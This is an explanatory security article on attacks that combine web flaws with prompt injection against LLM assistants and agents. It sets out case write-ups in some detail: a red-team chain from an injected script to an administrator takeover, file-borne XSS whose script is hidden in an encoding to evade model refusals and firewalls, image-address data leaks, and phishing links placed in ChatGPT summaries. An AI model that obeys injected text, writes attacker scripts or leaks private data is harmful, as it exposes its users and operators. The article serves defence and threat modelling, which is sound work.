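# Attacks that combine web vulnerabilities with prompt injection, and how to defend LLM applications against them

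## The web flaws, prompt injection, and how they combine

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Many web applications now use one for tasks such as answering customers' questions or summarising a user's email. The LLM may also work as an agent, calling other software ("tools") to look up records, send messages or run code. These applications have the weaknesses of any website, and another specific to language models, which is that the text a model reads can change what it does.

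Some attacks combine web flaws with prompt injection. For example, an attacker hides instructions in an email, the victim's assistant follows them while summarising the inbox, and the page that displays the assistant's answer lets the browser send part of it to the attacker's server. This is an attack chain, a sequence in which each weakness lets the attacker exploit the next. The first step depends on how language models work, and the last depends on the behaviour of browsers, which are older and better understood.

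### How a browser keeps sites apart

A person may have a bank, a mailbox and an unknown blog open in one browser, which runs code from all three. To stop the blog's code from reading the mail, the browser gives every page an origin, which consists of the scheme (http or https), host name and port number of its address. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains that a script from one origin may not read another origin's data, and that two origins are different if any of the three parts differ. Even a subdomain of a company's site therefore has a different origin from the main site. According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, the policy is meant to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

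The policy restricts reading much more than sending. A page may submit a form to any origin. It may also load an image or a video from any origin, but its scripts cannot read what comes back.

Cookies make this risky. A cookie is a small piece of text that a server gives the browser and that the browser returns with later requests to that server. After a login, a session cookie tells the server which user is asking. The browser chooses cookies by the destination of a request, and by default it may attach them even when a page from elsewhere caused the request. The SameSite setting limits this. According to MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, the strict form of the setting makes the browser withhold the cookie from every request that another site starts. But two subdomains of one domain count as the same site even though they are different origins, so the setting gives no protection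 against a hostile subdomain.

Some applications instead keep the proof of login in local storage, which the browser maintains separately for each origin. The proof is then a token, a string of characters that grants access to the account. Auth0's *Secure Browser Storage* notes that other origins cannot read this store, but that the separation does not protect against a hostile script running inside the page. Y-Security's *HTML5 Security Cheat Sheet* therefore advises developers to keep session identifiers out of local storage, where JavaScript can always reach them, and suggests cookies with the HttpOnly flag, which hides a cookie from scripts. The flag prevents a hostile script from stealing the session identifier, but the script can still send requests from the victim's browser with the cookie attached.

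A site can also send the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP) that sets which scripts its pages may run and where they may load other content from. The quick reference guide *Content Security Policy (CSP)* lists images among the content a policy can restrict, which is important for assistants. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a working draft of the standard, warns that CSP is "not intended as a first line of defense" against injected content. CSP limits the harm when a site's own handling of untrusted text has failed.

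"Sandbox" can refer to any of several boundaries meant to contain untrusted content or code. It can be the browser's separation of origins, a restricted frame (a page within a page, with some of its powers removed), or an isolated machine on which an assistant runs generated code. An attack that "escapes the sandbox" may have crossed only one of these boundaries. A marker inside a prompt that labels some text as untrusted is not a sandbox, because no mechanism enforces it.

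### Four web flaws

Cross-site scripting (XSS) puts an attacker's script inside a page that the victim trusts. If a shop displays customer reviews exactly as typed, an attacker can submit a script as a review, and every later visitor's browser will run it. Because the script came from the shop, it has the shop's origin and can read whatever the shop's own scripts can read, including a token in local storage. It can also easily send that data to the attacker. *Cross Site Scripting*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison course chapter, describes a script that creates an image whose address contains the victim's cookies. When the browser requests the image, the attacker's server receives the cookies. The usual remedy for XSS is output encoding, which converts the characters that would start a script into characters that the browser only displays.

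Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) needs no script in the trusted page. In MDN's example, a logged-in bank customer visits the attacker's page, which automatically submits a hidden form to the bank with the attacker as payee. If the browser attaches the bank's cookie, the bank receives what looks like a valid order from its customer. The attacker cannot read the bank's reply but does not need to. The attack works when a request changes something on the server, the server relies on cookies alone to recognise the user, and the attacker can predict every parameter. A CSRF token removes the last condition. It is an unpredictable value that the bank puts in its own form, and the bank refuses any request that lacks it.

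In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. For example, a chat site might fetch every link that users post so it can show a preview. If an attacker posts the address of an administration page on the company's internal network, the server can open the page even though the attacker can't from outside, and the preview shows its contents.

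Insecure direct object reference (IDOR) is the simplest of the four. A customer viewing invoice 1041 on a supplier's site changes the number in the address to 1042 and sees a stranger's invoice, because the server checks that the invoice exists but not whether it belongs to that customer. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), an advisory that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with the US National Security Agency and CISA's Australian counterpart, attributes such flaws to inadequate authentication and authorisation checks. An attacker may also be able to change or delete records.

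CSRF and SSRF are both examples of what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker induces a component to use privileges that the attacker lacks. In CSRF, the component is the browser, which has the bank's cookie. In SSRF, it is the preview server, which can reach the internal network.

### Prompt injection

An LLM application usually builds its prompt by combining the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any emails, web pages or records the task requires. The model receives the prompt as a single text and continues it. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.

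In direct injection, the attacker is the person typing. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, give the example of a user who asks for a summary of a news article and then demands the application's own prompt. Without a check, the model may supply both the summary and the prompt. When they tried known techniques on ten commercial applications, they had partial success on only two. Some applications treated the input as material to analyse rather than a question to answer, and others enforced formats that happened to interfere with the attacks. So they built a tool, HouYi, that infers an application's purpose from its answers and adapts the injected text to fit. It worked on 31 of 36 applications.

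In indirect injection, the attacker doesn't need to interact with the application. They put instructions in content that the model will later read for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text to their CV telling the model to approve the job application. The model treats that text as an instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

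Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced this form of the attack and demonstrated it on real products. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open beside it in the browser, was open to influence from text on the page that the user could not see. They distinguish several ways of delivering such text:

- The attacker leaves it on a public page or in a code repository and waits for the model to retrieve it.
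- The attacker sends it, for example in an email that an assistant will process.
- The user carries it in unawares, by copying text from a hostile site and pasting it into a chat.
- The attacker conceals it in an image or an encoding, or plants a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one.

A language model cannot simply ignore commands that arrive inside data, because it has no built-in way to separate the two. It works on tokens (here, fragments of text, unrelated to the tokens above) and predicts the next one from all those before it, whoever wrote them. David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text from a web form becomes part of a query written in SQL, the language applications use to query databases. Developers can eliminate SQL injection with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the user's text so that the database never interprets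 the text as a command. Against prompt injection, they can add filters that look for attacks, train models to give priority to the developer's instructions, or mark which passages are data, but the model's underlying mechanism still doesn't distinguish commands from data. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as developers can eliminate SQL injection.

Other researchers stress the resemblance to older flaws. Liu and colleagues modelled their attack on SQL injection and XSS. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLM and web security, presents prompt injection as an evolution of those flaws. MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, now lists prompt injection as "Improper Neutralization of Input Used in LLM Prompt Construction", which suggests that proper neutralisation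 is available. The analogy is accurate about the attacker's path, since in every case data ends up working as an instruction, but it is misleading about the cure. Singh and colleagues observe that XSS exploits the syntax of code while prompt injection works through meaning and context, and nobody has an equivalent of the parameterised query for meaning.

### What makes an attack hybrid

Greshake and colleagues recognised in 2023 that a compromised model could give attackers a way into the systems connected to it. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) later sorted prompt injections by how the text arrives, what form it takes and how it spreads. One of the forms is "hybrid" threats, which combine injection with a conventional exploit such as XSS, CSRF or SQL injection. The term is useful without the paper's much broader claim that conventional web defences fail against such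 attacks. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu all work for Preamble, a company that sells guardrails (filters and other measures meant to stop a model from following injected instructions).

A hybrid attack needs both a conventional web flaw and an LLM acting on text an attacker supplied. A real attack counts as hybrid if repairing the web flaw would stop it and keeping the attacker's text from influencing the model would also stop it.

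These attacks run in two directions, and a single attack can use both in turn. In one, the model passes the attacker's text to a web sink, a component where text takes effect, such as a browser page, a database or a command line. For example, an assistant might write a script into its answer on a page that runs whatever the assistant writes. In the other, a web flaw delivers the attacker's text to the model. For example, a forged request might start a conversation in the victim's assistant with words the victim never typed.

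Some cases don't fit the definition neatly. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes an assistant that keeps a persistent memory about its user. When the user visits a hostile page, the page sends a forged request to the memory service, which stores a false note, for example that a certain wallet is the institution's verified one for payments. No model reads anything malicious until a later, apparently unrelated session, when the user asks how to pay and the assistant retrieves the note.

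This is a hybrid attack with a delay in the middle. A CSRF check would have kept the note out, and the note would have been harmless if the model had not relied on it. The attack is also prompt injection if the note contains an instruction, but the note may contain only a false statement. The definition therefore requires text supplied by an attacker, which need not include a command.

A leak through a plain image link is harder to classify. An attacker injects instructions for the assistant to include an image in its answer, with private data from the conversation written into the image's address. When the browser requests the image, it sends the data to the server at that address. No script runs, and the same-origin policy allows the request because it lets pages load images from anywhere. On an ordinary forum, letting strangers embed outside images is a modest risk, because a stranger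 who writes a comment does not know what is in the reader's mailbox. The risk is greater with an assistant, which may have just read that mailbox. The page lets untrusted text determine where the browser sends requests, and a CSP that restricted those requests would stop this leak. It therefore makes sense to count the case as hybrid, though someone who reserves "flaw" for outright bugs would call it prompt injection plus a permissive default.

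Jailbreaking alone is not a hybrid attack, because repairing every web flaw in the application would not stop it. A user persuades a model to drop its restrictions, typically, as Greshake and colleagues describe it, by inventing a scenario in which none apply. Liu and colleagues' thefts of application prompts are not hybrid either, since their study explicitly excluded attacks on an application's front end. A jailbreak would become part of a hybrid attack if the text the model produced then ran as a script in another user's browser.

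### Does the model create the flaw?

The same August 2026 paper by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian has the fullest classification of these attacks. They name each class LLM2X, read as "LLM to X", where X is the conventional flaw. Besides the four flaws above and SQL injection, they include command injection, where text becomes part of an operating-system command. Another class involves template engines, which fill in pages on the server and can evaluate code inside a template. The last involves parsers for XML, a document format in which a reference can make the parser open a file or an address.

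| Class | Where the flaw sits | What the model contributes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2SQLi | Database access with excessive permissions | A query built from the attacker's request | Documented |
| LLM2XSS | Page that displays output as live HTML | HTML containing a script | Documented |
| LLM2SSTI | Template engine that evaluates model output | Template code | Documented |
| LLM2CommandInjection | Tool that builds commands unsafely | A tool input with an extra command | Documented |
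| LLM2IDOR | Record lookup with no ownership check | Another person's record number | Documented |
| LLM2CSRF | Memory service that accepts forged requests | Later use of the stored text | Constructed |
| LLM2XXE | XML parser that follows external references | A document containing such a reference | Constructed |
| LLM2SSRF | Tool that fetches any address | An internal address | Constructed, then tested |

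"Documented" means that earlier research or a public report describes the exploitation. The "constructed" classes are scenarios that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian developed by analogy, though the label slightly understates the evidence for two of them. They built a working application to test the SSRF class on seven models, and for CSRF they cite a December 2025 article on attacks against the memory of AI browsers as a representative example. They leave out attacks that end with the application running model-written code because they consider these outside traditional web flaws.

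In seven of the eight classes, the attack passes from the model to a sink, but in LLM2CSRF the web flaw comes first and the model second. McHugh and colleagues use "CSRF" for nearly the reverse, where injected text induces an agent to make an unauthorised change with the agent's own privileges. Describing an attack as one that "combines CSRF and prompt injection" therefore leaves unclear which came first, and the two orders need different fixes.

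The classification's main argument is that the model usually carries an attack to a flaw that already exists in another component, rather than creating the flaw itself. In the IDOR case, a shop's public chatbot accepted order numbers in ordinary language and passed them to a lookup function, which returned customers' email addresses and delivery details to whoever asked. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian label the attacker's messages prompt injection, although the one they reproduce is little more than a polite request for a stranger's contact details. The flaw would remain if a web form replaced the chatbot. XSS is similar, because a page that runs untrusted HTML is flawed whether a person or a model wrote the HTML.

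Singh and colleagues reach a similar view from a review of 105 studies. They criticise earlier surveys for treating the model as the endpoint of an attack when it is often a conduit to something else. They match each LLM risk to its nearest web weakness by entry point, processing, boundary crossed and result. This conceptual mapping shows that the carrier account fits the literature, but it does not measure how often real attacks follow the pattern.

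That explanation fits the database case less well. The model writes the entire SQL query, and the database receives a well-formed command from a component with permission to send it. Parameterised queries are not enough here, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian acknowledge, because the attacker influences the command and not just a value inside it. It seems strained to say that the flaw was there all along. One can locate it in the permissions, since the chatbot's database account could read every table and run any statement, but hardly anyone would give an anonymous visitor that access, which is in effect what putting a model in between did.

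Prompt injection can also give outside attackers a route to an existing flaw they couldn't otherwise reach. The vulnerable tool in the command-injection case was of a kind that often runs on a developer's own machine, where an outsider may have no way to contact it directly. But a poisoned file in a code repository could reach it through the developer's coding assistant. A team that had left such a flaw unrepaired because no outsider had access to it would need to reconsider that decision.

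A model with tools is a confused deputy in the same sense as the browser in CSRF, because it has access that the attacker lacks and the attacker's text induces it to use that access. A bank can fix its side of the CSRF problem by putting an unpredictable value in a form, but David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" that no comparable fix will repair. He recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, whatever the model has read. If an application could not tolerate the remaining risk, he advises that it may not be a good use for an LLM.

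## Tracing how an attacker's text could reach private data

A safeguard outside the model helps only if it is on a route that an attacker's text can take, so securing an application starts with mapping those routes. Security engineers usually draw a data-flow diagram, which shows the people and outside systems that use an application, the processes that handle data, the places that store it, and the flows between them. For hybrid attacks, they can draw most of the diagram from four lists: the text the model reads, the places its output goes, the privileges in use at each step, and the requests that leave the application.

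### Four lists and the paths between them

The list of sources should cover everything that can enter the prompt and who can write it. User input and fetched web pages are obvious entries, but others are easy to miss. Simon Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026) collects reports of attacks that arrived through a sales-enquiry form, a support email that another program had turned into a ticket for developers, and white text on the white background of a PDF. The list should also include an assistant's memory of earlier sessions, and the application's own database if outsiders can add records to it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a planted database record that makes a chatbot tell users there are no job postings.

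The list of sinks covers every place the output goes, such as a page, a database query, a command or a tool's parameters. The trace needs to continue past storage, because an answer saved as a report or ticket may later appear in someone else's browser.

For each of these steps, the map should also record whose privileges apply. Willison recounts a scenario from the research group General Analysis in which a developer's coding assistant connects to Supabase, a database service, through a role that skips the rules on who may read which rows. A customer could file a support ticket telling the assistant to copy secret tokens into the ticket, where the customer could read them. Supabase's documentation recommends a read-only connection, which would prevent the copying. Privileges can also change along a path. When a browser displays an answer, any script in it runs with the viewer's session,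 and the viewer may not be the person who asked the question.

Outbound requests include those made by the browser and those made by the server. Examples are image loads, link previews, web searches, emails and calls to outside services. As the Supabase case shows, a write to a shared record can also leak data if the attacker can read the record.

To join the lists, a reviewer starts from each source an outsider can write to, follows the text through the model to every sink it could influence, and notes the privileges there and any outbound request that could follow. A path needs repair if it can leak private data, make a change the user didn't ask for, or run code. Marking where ordinary code enforces a limit also helps, because instructions in the prompt don't enforce limits.

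Even a modest system produces a large map. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) diagrammed a business system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. It had 10 processes (only three of them assisted by a model), seven data stores and 27 data flows. They applied three published methods for finding threats. The methods produced different results and offered limited help with problems in the software supply chain and in how people use the system.

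They also analyzed only the processes the model assisted and the flows directly in and out of them. That is a sensible way to save work when looking for prompt injection, but it could miss a hybrid attack whose web flaw is in a dashboard or login system several steps from the model.

A map also goes out of date. Blue41's *Beyond the lethal trifecta* points out that a code change can open a flow that nobody modelled. Blue41 sells monitoring for running agents, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but it applies to any team that adds tools after the security review.

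### The lethal trifecta as a quick test

There is a faster check that a team can make before drawing the whole map. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

An email assistant usually has all three, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can reply. Sometimes a single tool provides all three, as GitHub's official connector for agents did when it could read issues that strangers had filed, access private repositories and publish changes.

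The remedy is to remove one of the three. Willison generally favours blocking the route by which data leaves, because this reduces usefulness the least, and he reports that vendors have fixed most published leaks this way. OpenAI did something similar in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests. Injected text can still distort an answer in that mode, but it has fewer ways to send data to an attacker.

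Restricting which URLs a model can open does not always stop it from leaking private data. Anthropic had barred Claude's page-fetching tool from opening URLs the model had composed itself, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site whose links led Claude through a name one letter at a time, and the sequence of pages it opened revealed the user's name, home city and employer to him. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

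Better models may weaken the case for removing anything. In August 2026 Anthropic published tests of Claude Code, its coding agent, in a mode where automated checks replace most requests for the user's approval. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that the checks could catch a malicious software package whose installation looked like routine work. The tests also covered only one agent and its checks, so a team building a different application can't assume the same protection.

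Willison (2025) acknowledged in *Prompt injection* that the trifecta covers only the theft of data. Blue41 gives the example of an insurer's agent that reads claim documents and can issue payouts. A claimant hides instructions in a document, and the agent pays the claimant. The insurer loses money, although no confidential data leaks.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test to include such cases. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised through human approval or another reliable check. For an email assistant, the developer could admit mail only from trusted senders, keep the assistant away from real data, or require the user to approve each draft.

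Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that any sensitive system counts under the second property, whether or not it holds private data. Meta also relabelled the two-property combinations in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading covers the insurer's agent, since a payment system is sensitive. But if every system worth protecting is sensitive, an agent that can make a consequential change already has two of the properties, and the rule only tests whether an outsider's text can reach that agent, which the map shows in more detail.

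Both tests examine the agent, but a hybrid attack may do its damage in a browser. If the model's output runs as a script on an administrator's page, the script can use the administrator's session to create accounts or change settings. This can happen even if the agent has no access to private data and no data leaves the application.

### From a chat message to an administrator's account

In June 2026 the security company Quarkslab published a write-up by Norak of a red-team exercise, an authorized attack on a client's systems. The team started with a low-privileged account on the client's live application and ended with an administrator's. To protect the client, Quarkslab demonstrates the attack on a lab copy, an invented medical assistant called FailMed AI. The original model was no longer available, so the lab uses a custom one set up to reproduce the findings. The lab can therefore show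 how the weaknesses fitted together, but not how reliably the original model complied.

The application let the team send a large number of prompts with an automated testing tool, and one of the answers contained a live image. The page was rendering markdown, which uses punctuation marks for formatting, links and images, and the model would repeat an image reference if a user asked for one. This alone was enough to leak data through an image's address. An attacker who persuaded a patient to submit a prepared prompt could have received a summary of the patient's medical data. The later takeover did not need the image, but it showed the team that the page treated model output as more than plain text.

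Next they asked the model to end an answer with HTML containing a script, and the page ran the script. This was XSS, but it was of little use to an attacker so far, because the script ran only in the attacker's own conversation.

The site had set none of the usual protective flags on the session cookie, which contained a JSON Web Token, a signed string that identifies the user. Without the HttpOnly flag, the attacker's script in the page could read the cookie and send it to another server. But the script could reach only the attacker's own cookie, which Quarkslab did not consider a profitable attack.

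The attacker still needed another user to load the script, and the conversation addresses made that possible. The application had no share button, but every conversation had a predictable address, and the server returned it to any logged-in user without checking who owned it. This IDOR was serious by itself, since it let users read each other's medical conversations. It also let the attacker send someone a working link to the attacker's own conversation, which already contained the script. When an administrator opened the link, the script ran in the administrator's session and sent the cookie to the attacker, who used it to log in as the administrator and take control of the platform.

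Checking for the trifecta would have flagged the image leak but could easily have missed this path. The model could repeat the script without access to private data, and the administrator's browser sent the request that leaked the cookie.

The possible repairs would have cut the paths in different places:

| Repair | Leak through an image | Theft of the administrator's cookie | Other actions by the script | Reading strangers' conversations |
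|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode HTML in the model's output | Still possible if the page converts markdown images | Stopped | Stopped | Still possible |
| Strict CSP covering scripts and images | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Still possible |
| HttpOnly flag on the cookie | Still possible | Stopped | Still possible | Still possible |
| Ownership check on conversations | Still possible | Stopped, unless the administrator may open the conversation | Stopped, with the same exception | Stopped |

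The exception in the last row matters because Quarkslab mentions administrators who review flagged conversations. An administrator allowed to open the attacker's conversation would pass an ownership check, and the script would still run. Encoding the model's output stops the script from running no matter who opens the page, which supports Quarkslab's view that the most important fix was to treat that output as untrusted and to validate and encode it. The ownership check is still necessary to keep other users from reading patients' conversations. Quarkslab also recommended a strict CSP, but doesn't report whether the client made the fixes.

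### What the number of stages says about severity

Quarkslab's chain joined several modest flaws into a severe attack, which might suggest that longer chains are worse. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, offer a way to check. They use "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware by exploiting an application's model, and divide such attacks into seven stages:

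1. **Initial access:** the attacker's text enters the prompt.
2. **Privilege escalation:** the text makes the model do something that its training or instructions should prevent.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the injected prompt uses the model to find out what data and tools are within reach.
4. **Persistence:** the instructions survive in memory or in a stored document.
5. **Command and control:** the assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
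6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other users, agents or applications.
7. **Actions on objective:** the attacker steals data, moves money, runs code or achieves some other goal.

Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They report that at least 21 crossed four or more stages, though their table adds up to 22. None crossed more than five. The share with four or more rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025–2026. (Their introduction gives the total as "at least fifteen", which matches the 2025–2026 figure alone.) Because they chose prominent cases, these figures don't measure how common long attacks are, and three cases are too few to say much about 2023.

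The number of stages in an attack does give some indication of its harm. Persistence makes an attack last longer, and lateral movement spreads it to more victims. Brodt and colleagues argue that an application which accepts injected text but offers no persistence, no way to spread and no high-impact actions is at lower risk than one that allows every stage. A longer chain also gives the defender more chances to stop the attack.

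The number of stages is a poor measure of how bad the outcome is, however. An account takeover in DeepSeek's chat application, which also used XSS, has only three stages in Brodt and colleagues' table. So do two attacks that made agents run malware, one against Anthropic's computer-use agent and one against the coding agent Devin. In both, the malware then gave the attacker persistence and remote control by conventional means, which the table leaves out because they operate outside the prompt. By contrast, a demonstration in which a prompt spread between agents until it saturated the system has four stages. Brodt and colleagues say that the capabilities of the compromised application limit severity, and that attackers may skip or merge stages.

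Another drawback of the scheme is that it has no separate stages for the web flaws in hybrid attacks. In the DeepSeek case, the XSS and the account takeover both fall under actions on objective. Quarkslab's unsafe page and unprotected cookie would probably go there too, although each needed its own fix.

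## Making model output safe to display

Quarkslab's first recommendation, to treat the model's output as untrusted, applies to every application that displays formatted answers. Models usually write in markdown, which a renderer converts to HTML. The page's code then inserts that HTML into the page. Many renderers also keep any HTML that was already in the markdown. If an attacker gets the model to write a script, the browser runs it like the site's own, because nothing in the page records who wrote it.

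### Reflected, stored and DOM-based scripts

Security engineers divide XSS into three forms. In reflected XSS, the server copies text from a request straight into its response, so the attacker has to get the victim to send that request, usually by clicking a link. In stored XSS, the application saves the text and shows it to later visitors. In DOM-based XSS, JavaScript running in the page writes the text into the DOM (document object model), the browser's working copy of the page.

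A single model answer can cause two of these types of XSS. Chat pages usually receive an answer as data and insert it with JavaScript, which makes the XSS DOM-based. If the application also saves the conversation, the same answer becomes stored XSS for anyone who opens that conversation later.

A server-side filter that examines finished pages will miss an answer that JavaScript inserts afterwards, so the check belongs in the code that inserts the answer. It also helps to save the model's original text and sanitise it (remove anything dangerous) at every display, because an improved sanitiser then protects old conversations as well as new ones.

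### DeepSeek: from an uploaded file to an account

In late 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger asked DeepSeek's chat application for a bulleted list of well-known XSS test strings. The page ran one of them, which used a frame element, as he describes in *DeepSeek AI* on his blog, Embrace The Red.

So far he had attacked only himself. To reach another user, he needed a document that the user might give to the model, and DeepSeek let people upload files for analysis. He also found that a single token in the browser's local storage was enough to take over a session. He prepared a text file that made the model write a frame containing a script that read the token. His demonstration only displayed the token on the screen, but the script could easily have been extended to send it to another server.

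Rehberger could not find a dedicated channel for security reports, so he used the application's contact form. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day later.

Rehberger had encoded the script in the file as a string of ordinary characters and added an instruction to decode it, because many models refuse obvious XSS strings and web application firewalls, which block requests that resemble known attacks, tend to catch them. An input filter examines text before the model decodes it, translates it or assembles it from pieces, and no list of forbidden strings covers every way of describing a script. A check on the output can more easily catch the script, since the text must by then be real HTML for the browser to run it.

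### The flaw keeps returning

Drupal is an open-source system for managing websites, and more than 27,000 sites use its AI module. The module and a related one have needed repeated repairs for the same kind of mistake:

| Advisory | Where the output could run as script | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Chat with an AI agent | 1.0.7, 1.1.7, 1.2.4 |
| 24 June 2026 | Previews of generated HTML or markdown | 1.2.17, 1.3.8, 1.4.3 |
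| 8 July 2026 | Reports from the separate AI SEO/GEO Analyzer | 1.1.3 |
| 2 September 2026 | Structured results in the chatbot | 1.3.13, 1.4.8 |
| 28 October 2026 | Five places, including the module's own sanitising service | 1.4.11, 1.5.2 |

Drupal (2025) attributed the first flaw to insufficient filtering of the model's responses. In its June advisory, *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), Drupal added that a preview could expose confidential parts of the exchange with the model. In its September advisory, also titled *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), Drupal gave the chatbot flaw a risk score of only 10 out of 25, because the attacker would need broad permissions on the site and the flaw affected only older agent set-ups.

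The July case shows most clearly how a stranger's text can reach an administrator. The analyser sent a page's content, including readers' comments, to a model and stored the resulting report as HTML for privileged users. A planted comment could therefore cause a script to run in a privileged user's browser. Drupal (2026) lists as a mitigating factor that prompt injection does not always succeed. However, an attacker can often post many comments, and if one attempt succeeds, the script stays in the stored report and can run when someone opens it.

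Digital Matters' *Drupal AI Module Advisories* (2026) covers the October group of eight advisories, five of them for XSS. The most serious flaw was in the service that other parts of the module use to remove scripts. The service did not check markdown links thoroughly enough, and an attacker could exploit the flaw without logging in, on a site with default settings. Drupal knew of no public exploit code. The fixes do not cover the 1.3 branch, which Drupal no longer supports, so a site that installed version 1.3.13 in September to repair its chatbot now has to move to a newer branch.

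Genspark is an AI assistant that lets users choose a model. *Wormable Stored XSS in Genspark AI Chat*, by the pseudonymous researcher vuvannam12082005, describes asking the model to repeat a line of HTML exactly. Gemini 3 Pro did so, and the page ran the script inside it. Claude was less likely to comply, though the write-up gives no success rates. Because the attacker could choose the model, the more resistant ones did not protect users. The script ran again after a reload and when anyone opened a shared link to the conversation. "Wormable" goes slightly beyond what was tested, which did not include a script that spread itself to new conversations. Genspark confirmed the flaw on 17 December 2025 and deployed a fix by the end of the month.

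A better model would have made even less difference in an attack on a business-management service. In *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*, the bug hunter ferreiraklet reports that the service's chat page rendered a private notation as HTML elements with any attributes the text specified. He also found an IDOR elsewhere in the service that let one customer overwrite another's business records. He combined the two by writing the notation into a victim's business name.

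The victim only had to ask an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar for the business. The assistant looked up the name and repeated it, and the renderer turned it into a frame whose script sent the victim's access token, which was valid for 30 days, to ferreiraklet. A firewall protected both parts of the service, but it apparently inspected only the beginning of each request, so he bypassed it with longer requests. In his write-up, he does not name the company or say whether it has fixed the flaws.

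The model answered correctly from a corrupted record. The planted name contained no instruction to the model, so training it to refuse injected commands would not have helped. An ownership check on the records would have kept the false name out, and a renderer that could not create frames or script attributes would have made it harmless.

### What an ordinary sanitiser lets through

GitLab hosts software projects, and its assistant Duo answers questions about them. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published in May 2025, describes an attack on a page that did sanitise its output. Duo read everything on the page it was discussing, so Legit's researchers could hide instructions in a comment, a commit message, the source code or the description of a merge request (a proposed change to the code).

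The researchers noticed that Duo's answers were formatted line by line as they arrived, because the page was converting markdown to HTML before it had the whole answer. They found that the browser rendered HTML placed inside a link's label. No script ran, because GitLab passed the answers through DOMPurify, a widely used sanitising library, but its default settings keep images, forms and links.

Duo works with the permissions of the person using it. The hidden instructions made it retrieve code from a private project that the victim could open, then leak the code using only an image's address. Legit's researchers argued that the same method could reveal confidential reports of unfixed vulnerabilities.

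Legit says streaming played a large part in the attack, and the SearchLeak attack also used a race between streaming and sanitising. But DOMPurify's default settings would have let Duo's image element through even in a finished answer. GitLab fixed this by blocking the rendering of elements, such as images and forms, that point to domains outside gitlab.com.

Legit reports that GitLab fixed both the HTML flaw and the prompt injection. According to Techzine, however, GitLab fixed the HTML rendering but told Legit that it did not consider the other prompt injection risks a security issue, because they did not directly lead to unauthorised access or code execution. Those risks included the model recommending a malicious software package and describing a malicious merge request as safe. A sanitiser would not catch either, because both are ordinary text.

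### Output that deceives without a script

Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, describes an attack of this sort on ChatGPT. Researchers at the security company added instructions to a software project's README, or introductory page, then opened it in Firefox and used the browser's option to have ChatGPT summarise the page. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary, followed by a false notice that someone had added a new device to the user's account. The notice included a clickable link to an address the researchers had chosen, with no sign that the link came from the web page.

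In a second version, the answer displayed a QR code. Scanning it opens the address on a phone, which bypasses the blocklists and link previews in the computer's browser, as well as any password manager there that would have noticed the wrong domain. A third version loaded an image from the researchers' server, which logged when ChatGPT had produced the answer, along with the user's IP address and browser type. The attack also worked from a web page that Permiso hosted.

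Permiso's first report to OpenAI, on 29 April, had XSS in its title. The revised report dropped the term, and none of the published demonstrations runs a script. OpenAI's disclosure programme marked the first report as not reproducible. It classified the revised one as not applicable and then as a duplicate, which implies that someone had already reported the issue. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) reported on 31 May that OpenAI appeared not to have implemented a fix. A day later, Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) recorded no answer from OpenAI to a request for comment. It is unclear whether OpenAI has changed the display since then, so it is prudent to assume that a summary can still contain a stranger's links.

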